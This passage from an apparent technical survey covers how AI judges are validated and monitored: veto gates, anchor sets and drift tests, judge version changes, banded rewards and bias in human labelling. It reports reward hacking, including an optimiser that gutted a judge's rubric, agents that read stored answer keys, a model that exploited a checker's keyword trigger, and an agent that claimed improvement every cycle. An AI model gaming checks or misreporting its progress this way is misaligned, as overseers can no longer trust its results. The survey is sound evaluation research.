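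In the simplest version, the human scores are the consensus scores times a single number, which can be negative if people prefer what the judges dislike. People then have to supply one number instead of a separate score for every item. With N items, d directions and n human comparisons, the expected loss above the best possible is about (N − 1)/(2n) for human data alone and d/(2n) + Δ when the judges supply the directions. Δ is the loss from human preferences that the directions can't express. Using the judges is better when

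nΔ < (N − 1 − d)/2.

For 20 items and one direction, the right side is 9, so Δ must be below 0.09 with 100 human comparisons and below 0.009 with 1,000. The more human labels there are, the smaller the mismatch between judges and people that justifies relying on the human data alone. The theorem assumes that the directions are known exactly, but in practice DIAL estimates them. It chooses the judges' weight by testing how well the fit predicts held-out human comparisons.

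The formulas also show which human comparisons are worth collecting. Comparing two items helps estimate the consensus multiplier only if their consensus scores differ. DIAL's analysis treats the human comparisons as random draws, so choosing pairs this way adds a step to the method. People don't have to see every item, as long as their comparisons distinguish all the directions.

### Gates that overrule the judge

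A gate gives the oracle a veto. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes PROCTOR, a production system in which one language model repeatedly rewrites another's prompt, mostly for contract review. Every proposed change goes through three stages.

1. A program counts the new examples and edits, looks for instructions to read files or run commands, and checks that the prompt still parses and asks for the same output format.
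2. A judge called the Teacher reads the change and decides whether it states a general rule or memorises particular test cases.
3. A program applies the change and reruns the tests. If the pass rate falls, it restores the old prompt.

A mechanical rejection stands even if the Teacher approved the change, and the Teacher's approval never reverses one.

A veto can only turn approvals into rejections, so it reduces wrong approvals but increases wrong rejections. Suppose the Teacher approves 90% of good changes and 30% of bad ones, while the checks pass 90% of good changes and 20% of bad ones. If their errors are independent, 81% of good changes and 6% of bad ones pass both. If the Teacher approves every bad change that the checks miss, 20% of bad changes get through, and the Teacher adds no protection beyond the checks.

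Over about 50 rounds on ten sets of tests, the mechanical stages blocked or reversed 13 changes. The Teacher had approved six of these, but they lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Two others exposed a fault in the gate's design, where the written guidance allowed three new examples per change but the program allowed only one. The order of the stages also saves money. In one run, diagnosing problems, drafting changes and reviewing them took about 15,000 tokens, while running the tests took about 45 million.

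The paper counts eleven ways the evaluation failed (its list has twelve entries) and sorts them into four groups: biased judges, faulty scoring software, wrong labels and reward hacking. A judge praised code that silently discarded errors, calling it defensive. In an early version, the optimiser replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder, and the scoring software gave every unreadable verdict a 3 out of 5. This happened to bring the scores closer to the expert ratings, so an automatic rule promoted the broken prompt. Reversed labels led the optimiser to delete correct rules about tax clauses. On one set of contracts, agents scored 100% when they found stored answer keys and 68% when they had no access to them.

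Several of these failures would pass a purely mechanical gate. The rule that promoted the broken prompt was deterministic, and a gate that relies on reversed labels protects the wrong behaviour. On tasks with free-form answers, the pass rate in PROCTOR's last stage comes from a model judge, so that gate is only partly an oracle. The evidence is a field report on one model family, with 9 to 100 cases per set of tests. It includes no controlled comparison of loops with and without the gates.

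### Self-report, a separate judge and a grounded gate

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) ran a small controlled comparison. An agent edited a website over six cycles to attract more sign-ups. A simulator that the agent couldn't reach calculated the sign-ups from features such as page size and the number of form steps. After each cycle, an evaluator either accepted the change or restored the previous version.

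The experiment tested the same agent with three different evaluators. The first relied on the agent's own report. The second was a stronger model that read the files, the changes and its own past verdicts. The third accepted a change only if the simulated sign-ups rose. Each evaluator had three runs, starting from an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

| Evaluator | Useless or harmful changes accepted | Real improvements accepted | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
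|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 100% | 100% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Separate judge | 40% | 63% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Gate using the simulator | 0% | 100% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent reported an improvement in every cycle, so its reports could not filter out bad changes, and 56% of the changes accepted based on them did not help. Of the changes the separate judge accepted, 44% did not help. The judge could see the page but not how visitors would respond to it, so it approved, for example, a redesigned header that looked like good practice but led to 23 fewer sign-ups.

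The gate has a perfect record by design, because the same simulator decided which changes to accept and measured their results. The preregistration draft counted an acceptance as false only if the change had exactly zero effect, and by that definition none of the three evaluators made a false acceptance. Park and Choi widened the definition to include changes that reduced sign-ups, and they disclose the amendment.

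The agent in the gate's runs also received the true sign-up figures along with the verdict, so those runs tested two treatments at once. When it received only the verdict, the final average was 110.0 instead of 113.0. This suggests the figures mattered little, but with three runs of each version and results from 92 to 130, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Even the verdict alone is truthful feedback, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the gate from the effect of the feedback.

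On a second task, success meant meeting five requirements visible in the files, such as a form with an email field. The judge accepted no useless changes, while half of the changes accepted on the agent's own report were useless. A separate judge can therefore be enough when the evidence of success is in the material it reads.

The simulator also had a blind spot. When the agent removed the email verification step, simulated sign-ups rose. The judge rejected the change because it would inflate the count with unverified users. This objection was sensible, but the gate could not take it into account.

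### Showing the judge the evidence

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* measured how much harm a judge's reports can do when the judge lacks the relevant material. The table gives the share of requirements met, or of correct answers, after one round of revision, as scored by a program or answer key.

| Report given to the system | Instruction following | Question answering | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
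| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| From a judge without the relevant material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| From a judge with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| None, only told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Exact result from the program or answer key | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The uninformed judge's effect on maths was within noise. On instruction following, the system fixed 90 unmet requirements with the judge's reports, about as many as the 98 it fixed without them. But it also broke 331 requirements it had already met, compared with 56 without the reports. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of the 331, and the system broke the other 146 while editing something else.

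The damage has a different explanation on the other tasks. On question answering, simply asking the system to revise did about as much harm as giving it the uninformed judge's reports. On maths, the bare request did far more harm than the reports, perhaps because a finished solution gives the system nothing new to check against and it starts changing right answers.

The instruction-following test was also extreme, because the judge never saw the instruction. In a more realistic version, the judge saw the user's request but not requirements such as format and length, as if these were in a separate system prompt. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 points.

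Seeing the material didn't guarantee useful reports. The informed judge in the table, a Gemini model, made the system slightly worse at maths, while an informed Claude Haiku 4.5 improved all three tasks, by 7.1, 15.7 and 5.7 points. In a separate test, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of a source text found 98% of the errors it found with the full text. Extra material can also do harm. When judges of news summaries saw a correct reference summary alongside the article, they lost 82% of the precision they had gained from seeing the article.

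### Keeping judge scores inside bands

Training needs a reward for every answer, but a gate supplies only pass or fail. GRPO, a common training method, compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question, so if they all pass or all fail, the model has no difference to learn from. A judge's scores would distinguish them, but adding these scores to the pass-or-fail result can give a wrong answer a higher reward than a right one.

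Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, prevent this with a method called HERO, in which the judge is a reward model. They split the answers to each question by the checker's verdict and rescale the scores within each part, so that u is 0 for the lowest score there and 1 for the highest. The reward is then

−α + 2αu for an answer that fails the check, and

1 − β + 2βu for an answer that passes.

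Failed answers stay between −α and α, and passed answers between 1 − β and 1 + β. The bands don't overlap as long as α + β is below 1.

The table compares this with a weighted sum of the checker's score (40%) and the judge's score (60%). The bands use α = β = 0.1.

| Answer | Checker | Judge's score | Weighted sum | Banded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right, but terse | 1 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
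| B: right and clear | 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.1 |
| C: wrong, but persuasive | 0 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.1 |
| D: wrong and muddled | 0 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.1 |

The average reward is 0.50 with either method. Under the weighted sum, the wrong answer, C, is 0.04 above average and the terse right answer, A, is only 0.02 above, so training encourages C more than A. With bands, A is 0.4 above average and C is 0.4 below.

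If the judge's scores always lie between 0 and 1, giving the checker more than half the weight also prevents the reversal. But reward-model scores often have no fixed range, so a weight that is safe for one set of answers can fail for another.

Even without a reversal, a sum can reward broken output. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a program that lacks a required function but gets 0.4 from a judge weighted at 0.5, for a total reward of 0.2. If the other programs in the group do worse, training makes such programs more likely. The paper recommends ignoring the judge whenever the check fails, or using it only to break ties among programs that pass.

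HERO does the opposite and gives failed answers higher rewards when the judge scores them higher. Which approach is better depends on why answers fail. If the checker often rejects right answers, the judge's scores can recover some of the lost information. If a failure means the program can't work, those scores only reward failures that look better. On maths problems, where strict checkers reject many right answers, grading the failed answers raised HERO's average from 59.4 to 61.4 on tests that are easy to check and from 62.2 to 68.4 on tests that are harder to check.

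The bands give no protection when every answer in a group fails. *Checking the Checkers* explains that the standard form of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If only C and D were in the group, this division would cancel the width of their band, so they would produce the same training signal at α = 0.01 as at α = 0.1. The judge alone would then determine what the system learns from that question.

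Tao and colleagues used HERO to train a model with 4 billion parameters on 2,000 maths problems with easily checked answers. The model averaged 62.0 on four tests of the same kind, compared with 58.3 after training on the checker alone and 56.4 on the reward model alone. On two tests with answers that are hard to check, the figures were 66.3, 57.1 and 54.6, although another language model, GPT-4o, graded those tests. When the training problems were also hard to check, HERO's lead over the checker on these two tests shrank from 9.2 points to 2.3. Using a reward model ten times larger brought no clear gain.

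Two later systems also combine checks with model scores. *VeriGate* (2026) trains on scores for individual reasoning steps and uses a gate to keep them separate from the verdict on the final answer. Adding that verdict to every step's score, with weights from 0 to 1, worked less well than the gate. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains models to predict how an agent's environment will respond, puts both signals on a common scale. A judge gives grades from 5 to 25, and for part of the data a program gives 0 or 25. The paper calls the program's verdicts an "objective anchor" against reward hacking. Any protection for the rest of the data depends on whether habits learned on the checked items carry over.

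### What strict checks cost

A veto also applies when the check is wrong. Studies collected in *Checking the Checkers* found that rule-based checkers accept 86–93% of correct answers to maths problems on average, but only 35–58% in general science. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, and most of these had failed because of language, formatting or notation. PROCTOR's check on quotations from contracts required a 50% overlap in words with the reference, so it also rejected correct quotations that left out standard wording.

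More lenient checks let more wrong answers through. Tao and colleagues compared several checks on 750 answers to maths problems that are hard to check. The strictest program accepted 10% of right answers and 0.3% of wrong ones, while a better program accepted 68% of right answers and no wrong ones. The reward model, at its most lenient setting, accepted 92% of right answers but also 46% of wrong ones. It would therefore be sensible to improve the program before handing its rejections to a judge.

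False rejections also make the training signal sparser. If each of G answers passes independently with probability p, the chance that a group teaches nothing is

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ.

If the system gets a question right 5% of the time, a perfect checker will mark every answer wrong in 66% of groups of eight. If the checker rejects half of the right answers, this rises to 82%. The loss of training signal may be greatest on hard problems, where training is most needed. *Checking the Checkers* reports that one verifier that worked without reference answers rejected 49% of right answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter.

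A check that makes the same mistake every time is also easier to exploit than one that errs at random. In a controlled experiment covered by the same survey, a checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". The system learned to use the word, and its accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. When such a trigger worked only half the time, the system did not learn to exploit it.

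Some qualities have no mechanical test. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), on building a language model for a company's internal requests, notes that checks don't necessarily assess whether an answer is complete, coherent or helpful. The developers kept the check as the main reward and added a penalty based on a reward model's score. The best results came from setting a separate threshold for each prompt, equal to the average score of eight answers from a much larger model. The penalty discourages answers that meet the formal requirements but are otherwise poor. However, the threshold is based on one model's scores for another model's answers, so this part of the reward doesn't come from an oracle.

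## Keeping the oracle signal independent and current

Gates, thresholds and statistical corrections all rely on labels collected at a particular time. The anchored operator also assumes that the oracle's scores never change and that the judge does not influence them. In practice, providers replace the judge, developers adapt their systems to it, and people who see its verdicts before labelling tend to agree with them.

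### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

Suppose a company monitors its chatbot with a judge, and the average score drops. The chatbot may have become worse, or the judge, which runs on another company's servers, may have become stricter. *Who Drifted* separates these explanations with an anchor set, which consists of human-labelled items that the evaluator fixes before monitoring starts. At regular intervals among the live items, the current judge also scores a randomly chosen anchor. A stricter judge lowers the scores of both live items and anchors, while a worse chatbot lowers only the live scores because the anchors' texts and labels stay the same.

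The evaluator has to check the anchors repeatedly, and ordinary statistical tests aren't designed for that. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run on new data every week, gives at least one false alarm in 93% of years even if nothing changes. The paper instead uses a test that works like a series of bets at fair odds.

1. For each anchor, compute g = (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2, which lies between 0 and 1. Let g₀ be the average of g over all the anchors for the original judge.
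2. Start with a stake of 1. After each anchor, multiply the stake by 1 + b(g₀ − g), where b is the size of the bet. The choice of b can depend only on earlier anchors, and a cap on b keeps the stake from going negative. This stake tends to grow if the judge becomes stricter. A second stake, with the sign reversed, tends to grow if the judge becomes more lenient.
3. Keep two such stakes for each of the R criteria that the judge scores. Raise the alarm when any stake reaches 2R/α, where α is the acceptable probability of a false alarm.

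If the judge hasn't changed, g averages g₀ and each multiplier averages 1, so no betting strategy can expect a profit. By Ville's inequality, such a stake has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c times its starting value. So the chance that any of the 2R stakes ever reaches 2R/α is at most α, no matter how long the monitoring lasts or how often the evaluator checks.

With five criteria and α = 0.1, the alarm threshold is 100. If a new judge scores 0.15 lower on one criterion, g falls by 0.075. With b = 1 and no noise, the stake then grows by 7.5% per anchor and reaches 100 after 64 anchors, or about 320 items if every fifth item is an anchor. A shift half as large takes about twice as long to detect.

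The guarantee is exact only if an unchanged judge keeps giving the anchors the same average score. That was true in the experiments, which used stored scores. A live judge's scores vary from call to call, so g₀ is an estimate, and even a small error in it can eventually set off the alarm. Scoring each anchor several times at the start reduces this error.

### Detection and misplaced blame

The experiments used streams of 1,200 items in which the change came after item 300, with 60 runs for each condition. One dataset contained chatbot answers and the other contained summaries. In the first experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge and scored slightly more leniently. With 200 anchors and one re-scored every five items, the test detected the replacement in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. Detection typically took around 500 items. When nothing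 changed, the test raised a false alarm in two of 60 runs on each dataset.

The alternatives did worse. A rolling test repeated after every anchor, which the paper describes as the industry default, gave false alarms on 75% of unchanged chatbot streams and 67% of unchanged summary streams. A classical change detector, tuned to limit false alarms, flagged the new judge in only 8% and 40% of runs.

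The second test gave the original judge a stricter prompt, which lowered most of its scores. This can set off the alarm on live scores before the anchors reveal the cause. The evaluator therefore waits for a set number of items after a live alarm, and blames the judge if the anchor alarm goes off by then. With a wait of 50 items, the rule wrongly blamed the system in 29 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and five of 120 on summaries. With a wait of 300, the figures fell to ten and zero. (The paper's abstract counts 240 correct runs on summaries, but its detailed results contain 120.)

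The system had also gotten worse in half of these runs, but the paper still counts "judge" as the right verdict because a changed judge makes the live alarm unreliable. A real decline in the system can therefore stay hidden until the evaluator sets a new baseline.

With too few anchors, the rule can mistake a shift in the judge for a fault in the system, which is worse than an unexplained alarm. In a test with 50 anchors, one re-scored every 20 items, and a large artificial shift in the judge, the rule attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs on chatbot answers and 58 of 60 on summaries. A developer who trusted those results would have withdrawn a system that had nothing wrong with it. The full-sized monitor cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every live item, and the anchors accounted for less than a third of that cost.

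### What changes when a new judge takes over

The betting test tracks averages, which can hide large changes in individual scores. For correctness, the two Gemini judges' averages differed by only 0.008, but they gave different scores to 30% of the chatbot answers.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open-weight judges grade the same machine-learning research proposals. The table shows the results for proposals outside their anchor set, with shifts measured in standard deviations.

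| Replacement | Shift in the average | Turnover in the top 30% | Main change | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | The average | Recalibrate the scores |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly zero | 39% | The order of the proposals | Rescore everything or keep the old judge |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 93% of scores on a single value | Don't use the new judge |

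Running the same version twice also reshuffles the top 30%. Changing the version added 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

The new Gemma judge was much stricter than the old one on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so its average score hardly changed and no constant correction can restore the old scores. The new Mistral judge's scores no longer carried information, but it still wrote specific reasons for each proposal. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it listed more for the flawed proposals than for the sound ones. An evaluator who read a few of its explanations would therefore have noticed nothing wrong.

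Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge on 48 labelled anchors, using about 200 calls, before it replaces the old one. The evaluator should reject the new judge if more than half of its scores share one value or if it barely separates sound proposals from flawed ones. If the new judge reorders items more than a rerun of the old judge would, the evaluator should rescore the items. If only the average score has moved, and more than 10% of items cross the acceptance threshold, recalibration is enough.

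They set these limits after seeing much of their data, so a later test on new judges is more informative. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the check indicated that recalibration was needed. Recalibrating reduced disagreement at the threshold from 33% to 19% on a larger set of proposals. But the anchors had shown only 12.5% disagreement, so they understated the change. For Gemma they overstated it, showing a shift of 0.30 compared with 0.11 on the larger set. A small, hand-picked anchor set can identify the kind of change better than the size of the change.

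A newer judge may not be more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested Qwen3 judges of increasing size and successive MiniMax releases on four datasets. Only two of the 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions showed an improvement that remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and both were between the Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. None of the MiniMax updates clearly helped, although the tests could have missed small gains. The best judge varied by dataset, and MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of the two answers was swapped.

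The software around the judge can also create apparent changes. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, pairs of judges debated before a final verdict, and measured accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points. Their program had replaced unreadable first-round verdicts with a vote for answer A without recording how often, so nobody can now tell how much of the gain came from the debate. They recommend storing the raw output and whether the program could read it.

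### A result that reversed within a month

A hosted judge may change while its name stays the same. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, studied an agent that chose among 11 prompting strategies and moved towards those whose answers GPT-4o preferred. The main measure was how far training on one kind of task changed the strategies the agent learned on another, with 0 meaning no effect. In May 2026 the average over eight runs was 1.18. In June, Liu repeated the experiment with the same model name and measured 0 in all eight runs.

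Liu attributes the reversal to an unannounced update, but the evidence is weak. Both sets of runs reached GPT-4o through a third-party service, so the provider's model may not have changed. On 27 June the strong effect returned when Liu used a different service. Liu describes this in one place as a replication on the official interface, but states elsewhere that no such replication took place. An exact zero in every run might also be the result of a technical fault, such as verdicts never reaching the agent.

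The cause of the reversal is unknown, but it is still a good reason not to rely on a single month's results from a hosted judge. Scoring the same labelled answers in both months would have helped show whether the judge had changed or the fault was elsewhere.

### Systems that outgrow the judge's validation

A judge can also become less reliable without changing. Dietz's *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* describes how this could happen with systems that search for documents and write answers from them.

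1. Researchers compare a judge with human assessors on existing systems and find good agreement.
2. Developers then build the judge, or a similar one, into new systems, for example to rank documents or filter training data. Human assessors confirm that the systems improve.
3. The judge now evaluates systems that have already used its preferences to choose their output, so its scores partly measure access to those preferences.
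4. Some of these systems outrank better ones, and organisations adopt them.

A judge can improve a system and still fail to evaluate it. Suppose the judge's score is an answer's true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A system writes ten drafts and submits the one the judge scores highest. On average, that draft scores 2.18 above a typical draft, of which 1.09 is quality and 1.09 is error. The judge's score therefore overstates the improvement by a factor of two. If a rival system's answers are 1.5 better in quality than a typical draft, people would prefer the rival, but the judge would score the first system higher.

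Switching to another judge wouldn't fix this if its errors correlated with the first judge's at 0.56, the level Hossain and colleagues measured for frontier judges on one benchmark. The second judge would credit the first system with an improvement of about 1.70 and also rank it above the rival.

The evidence for the four steps is uneven. For the second step, Dietz cites studies in which human assessors confirmed the gains. One of these studies used a judge to rerank submissions to TREC, a long-running evaluation campaign for search systems. For the third step, she cites studies in which judges became unreliable when they evaluated systems that contained a judge. Zhou's self-play experiment shows a related effect, in which a frozen judge accepted more wrong answers after the system had trained on the judge's verdicts.

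Dietz argues that adoption across the field will make such failures widespread and that inferior systems will win as a result, but she doesn't measure either effect. She also argues that a judge can't tell systems apart once they reach the limit of the judge's knowledge. She proposes a way to test this but reports no results.

Dietz's remedy is to have people assess current systems in every evaluation cycle. She argues that developers can copy most other safeguards, such as panels of judges or varied prompts, into the systems themselves, but can't build in human judgment in the same way. This is true only of new judgments, because developers can train on human labels once these are public. Her argument therefore supports repeated assessment more strongly than it supports one large human-labelled benchmark. She also recommends splitting the judge's task into narrow questions and basing them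 on human-written material that a model couldn't guess from the query, though she concedes that such material is becoming harder to write.

An anchor set doesn't replace these assessments, because an unchanged judge gives the anchors the same scores even after the systems adapt. The evaluator also has to measure the judge's error rates on newly labelled output.

| What changed | Scores on the anchors | Live scores | Judge's error rates on newly labelled output |
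|---|---|---|---|
| The system became worse | Unchanged | Fall | Unchanged |
| The judge became stricter | Fall | Fall | Change |
| The system adapted to the judge | Unchanged | Rise | More wrong answers accepted |
| People's standards changed | Unchanged | Unchanged | Change |

The third row is the most dangerous for an evaluator without new labels, because rising live scores look like progress. The fourth row describes a limitation that *Who Drifted* acknowledges. If people's standards change and the provider updates the judge to match them, the anchor alarm may go off even though the new judge is better. The evaluator then has to relabel the anchors.

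### Labels that follow the judge's verdict

New labels help only if people assign them independently of the judge. Many evaluation tools show people the judge's verdict and ask them to correct it. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that people often then approve the verdict without properly checking it. It cites an experiment by Agudo and colleagues (2024), in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong. Some tools then put the corrected verdicts in the judge's prompt as examples, which passes the bias back to the judge.

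*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) measured how suggestions from a language model affect people who label quotations. Without suggestions, all five annotators agreed on 8% of cases. When the interface highlighted the model's labels in advance, they agreed on 38%, and their labels moved closer to the model's. The task was subjective, so the suggestions may have drawn attention to labels that people had overlooked. But the extra agreement can't count as independent confirmation of the model's labels, because all five annotators saw the same suggestions.

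In a smaller study, *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's emotion labels on 40 passages and agreed with them 70–80% of the time. Agreement fell only slightly when the annotators worked without seeing the model's labels, but the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers kept the labels visible for the next 160 passages. A comparison with two annotators and 40 passages could have missed a moderate effect.

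Experts who defer to the judge only some of the time still bias the correction. In the earlier example, the judge passes 72% of answers when only 64% are right. If the experts see its verdicts and accept half of its mistakes in each direction, they will mark 68% of the answers as right. The judge's measured bias is then 0.04 instead of 0.08, and the corrected estimate is 0.68 instead of 0.64. A larger sample would narrow the uncertainty around 0.68 without moving the estimate closer to 0.64.

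Judges similarly move towards earlier scores, as Kapetanovic and colleagues found for seven of their eight models. Of the 192,000 evaluations they attempted, 185,271 gave a usable score. Grades fell least on code review. The lower grades reduced the share of texts that reached the pass mark by 22 percentage points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 14 for GPT-4.1.

In the test on industry data, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of an earlier classifier's mistakes without the metadata and 11.3% when the metadata gave a wrong label. The reported 48% of error corrections blocked is the relative fall between these two rates. When the classifier had been right and the metadata gave a wrong label, accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%.

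As with the grades, these falls reflect the whole metadata block, but a revision notice alone didn't reduce corrections. Keeping earlier verdicts out of the prompt is especially important for anchors. If the prompt reveals an anchor's human label, the judge may move towards it and appear accurate on the anchors while its other verdicts get worse.

### A procedure for collecting and protecting labels

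Blind labelling comes first, because it prevents people from confirming the judge's mistakes. The evaluator draws a random sample of recent output, and experts label it before they see any verdict, earlier score or system name. If they later see the judge's verdict and change their minds, the evaluator stores both labels and uses the first to measure the judge's error. Blind labelling takes longer, but it is better to label fewer items than to show experts the verdicts first, because even a large set of labels copied from the judge can't reveal its bias.

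Blind labels also have problems. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* points out that people find it hard to reduce a long answer to one number, and that their criteria shift as they grade. It suggests that experts instead list the information a good answer must contain and let a model look for it. The experts should write the list without seeing a model's draft, or the same bias can enter the list. A person also needs to check the model's decisions about which points are present from time to time.

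Before anyone tunes the judge, the evaluator randomly splits the labels into three parts: one for calibration and tuning, one for the anchor set, and one for a hidden audit. The audit items stay out of prompts, rewards and the choice between versions. This prevents a loop from improving only on the items that guide it, as RecurSE's judge did late in training. Every decision that depends on the audit reveals a little about it, so the evaluator should report only overall results and replace the audit items after repeated use.

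The refresh rule prevents the evaluator from using old labels to validate a new judge or new systems. It needs two triggers because the anchors reveal changes in the judge, while newly labelled output reveals adaptation by the systems. After an anchor alarm, the evaluator suspends decisions based on the judge, identifies the kind of change, and then recalibrates, rescores or returns to the old version. If the error on new output exceeds the agreed tolerance, the evaluator collects more labels and retunes the judge. The bound on error growth between full resets then gives the longest safe interval, provided that the evaluator re-estimates the judge's error from the new labels.

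Netflix uses a rule of this kind for the short texts that explain its recommendations. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which people rate about 300 new explanations a week. If the judge's agreement with them falls past a threshold, the system retunes the judge's rubric, subject to human review. With 300 ratings and agreement near 90%, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points, so one week's ratings can reveal a five-point drop but not a drop of one or two points. A five-week trial compared recommendations with and without explanations, so it didn't test whether the rule works.

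Kong and colleagues add each week's ratings to the benchmark they use for tuning. This is safe if they measure the judge on new ratings before adding them. They also treat a lasting fall in the pass rate for first drafts as a sign that the generator has worsened. A stricter judge would cause the same fall, so only the human ratings or an anchor set can confirm the cause.

Leak control keeps the labels from reaching the models they are meant to check. The evaluator removes earlier scores and revision histories from the judge's prompt, and keeps anchor labels and audit items out of training data and worked examples. Re-scoring an anchor on a hosted judge sends the anchor's text to the provider, but the label can stay on the evaluator's own systems.

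Public items are especially likely to leak. In Zhang and Yang's study, which used proposals drawn from conference papers, the newer Qwen judge correctly identified 29% of them and the older one 12%. This doesn't prove that the papers were in the training data, since a model can sometimes infer a title. To check for leaks, the evaluator can compare the judge's error on old anchors with its error on new items of the same kind and difficulty. If the error is much lower on the old anchors, the evaluator should replace them. The same judge should score both sets during the changeover to give the new anchors a baseline.
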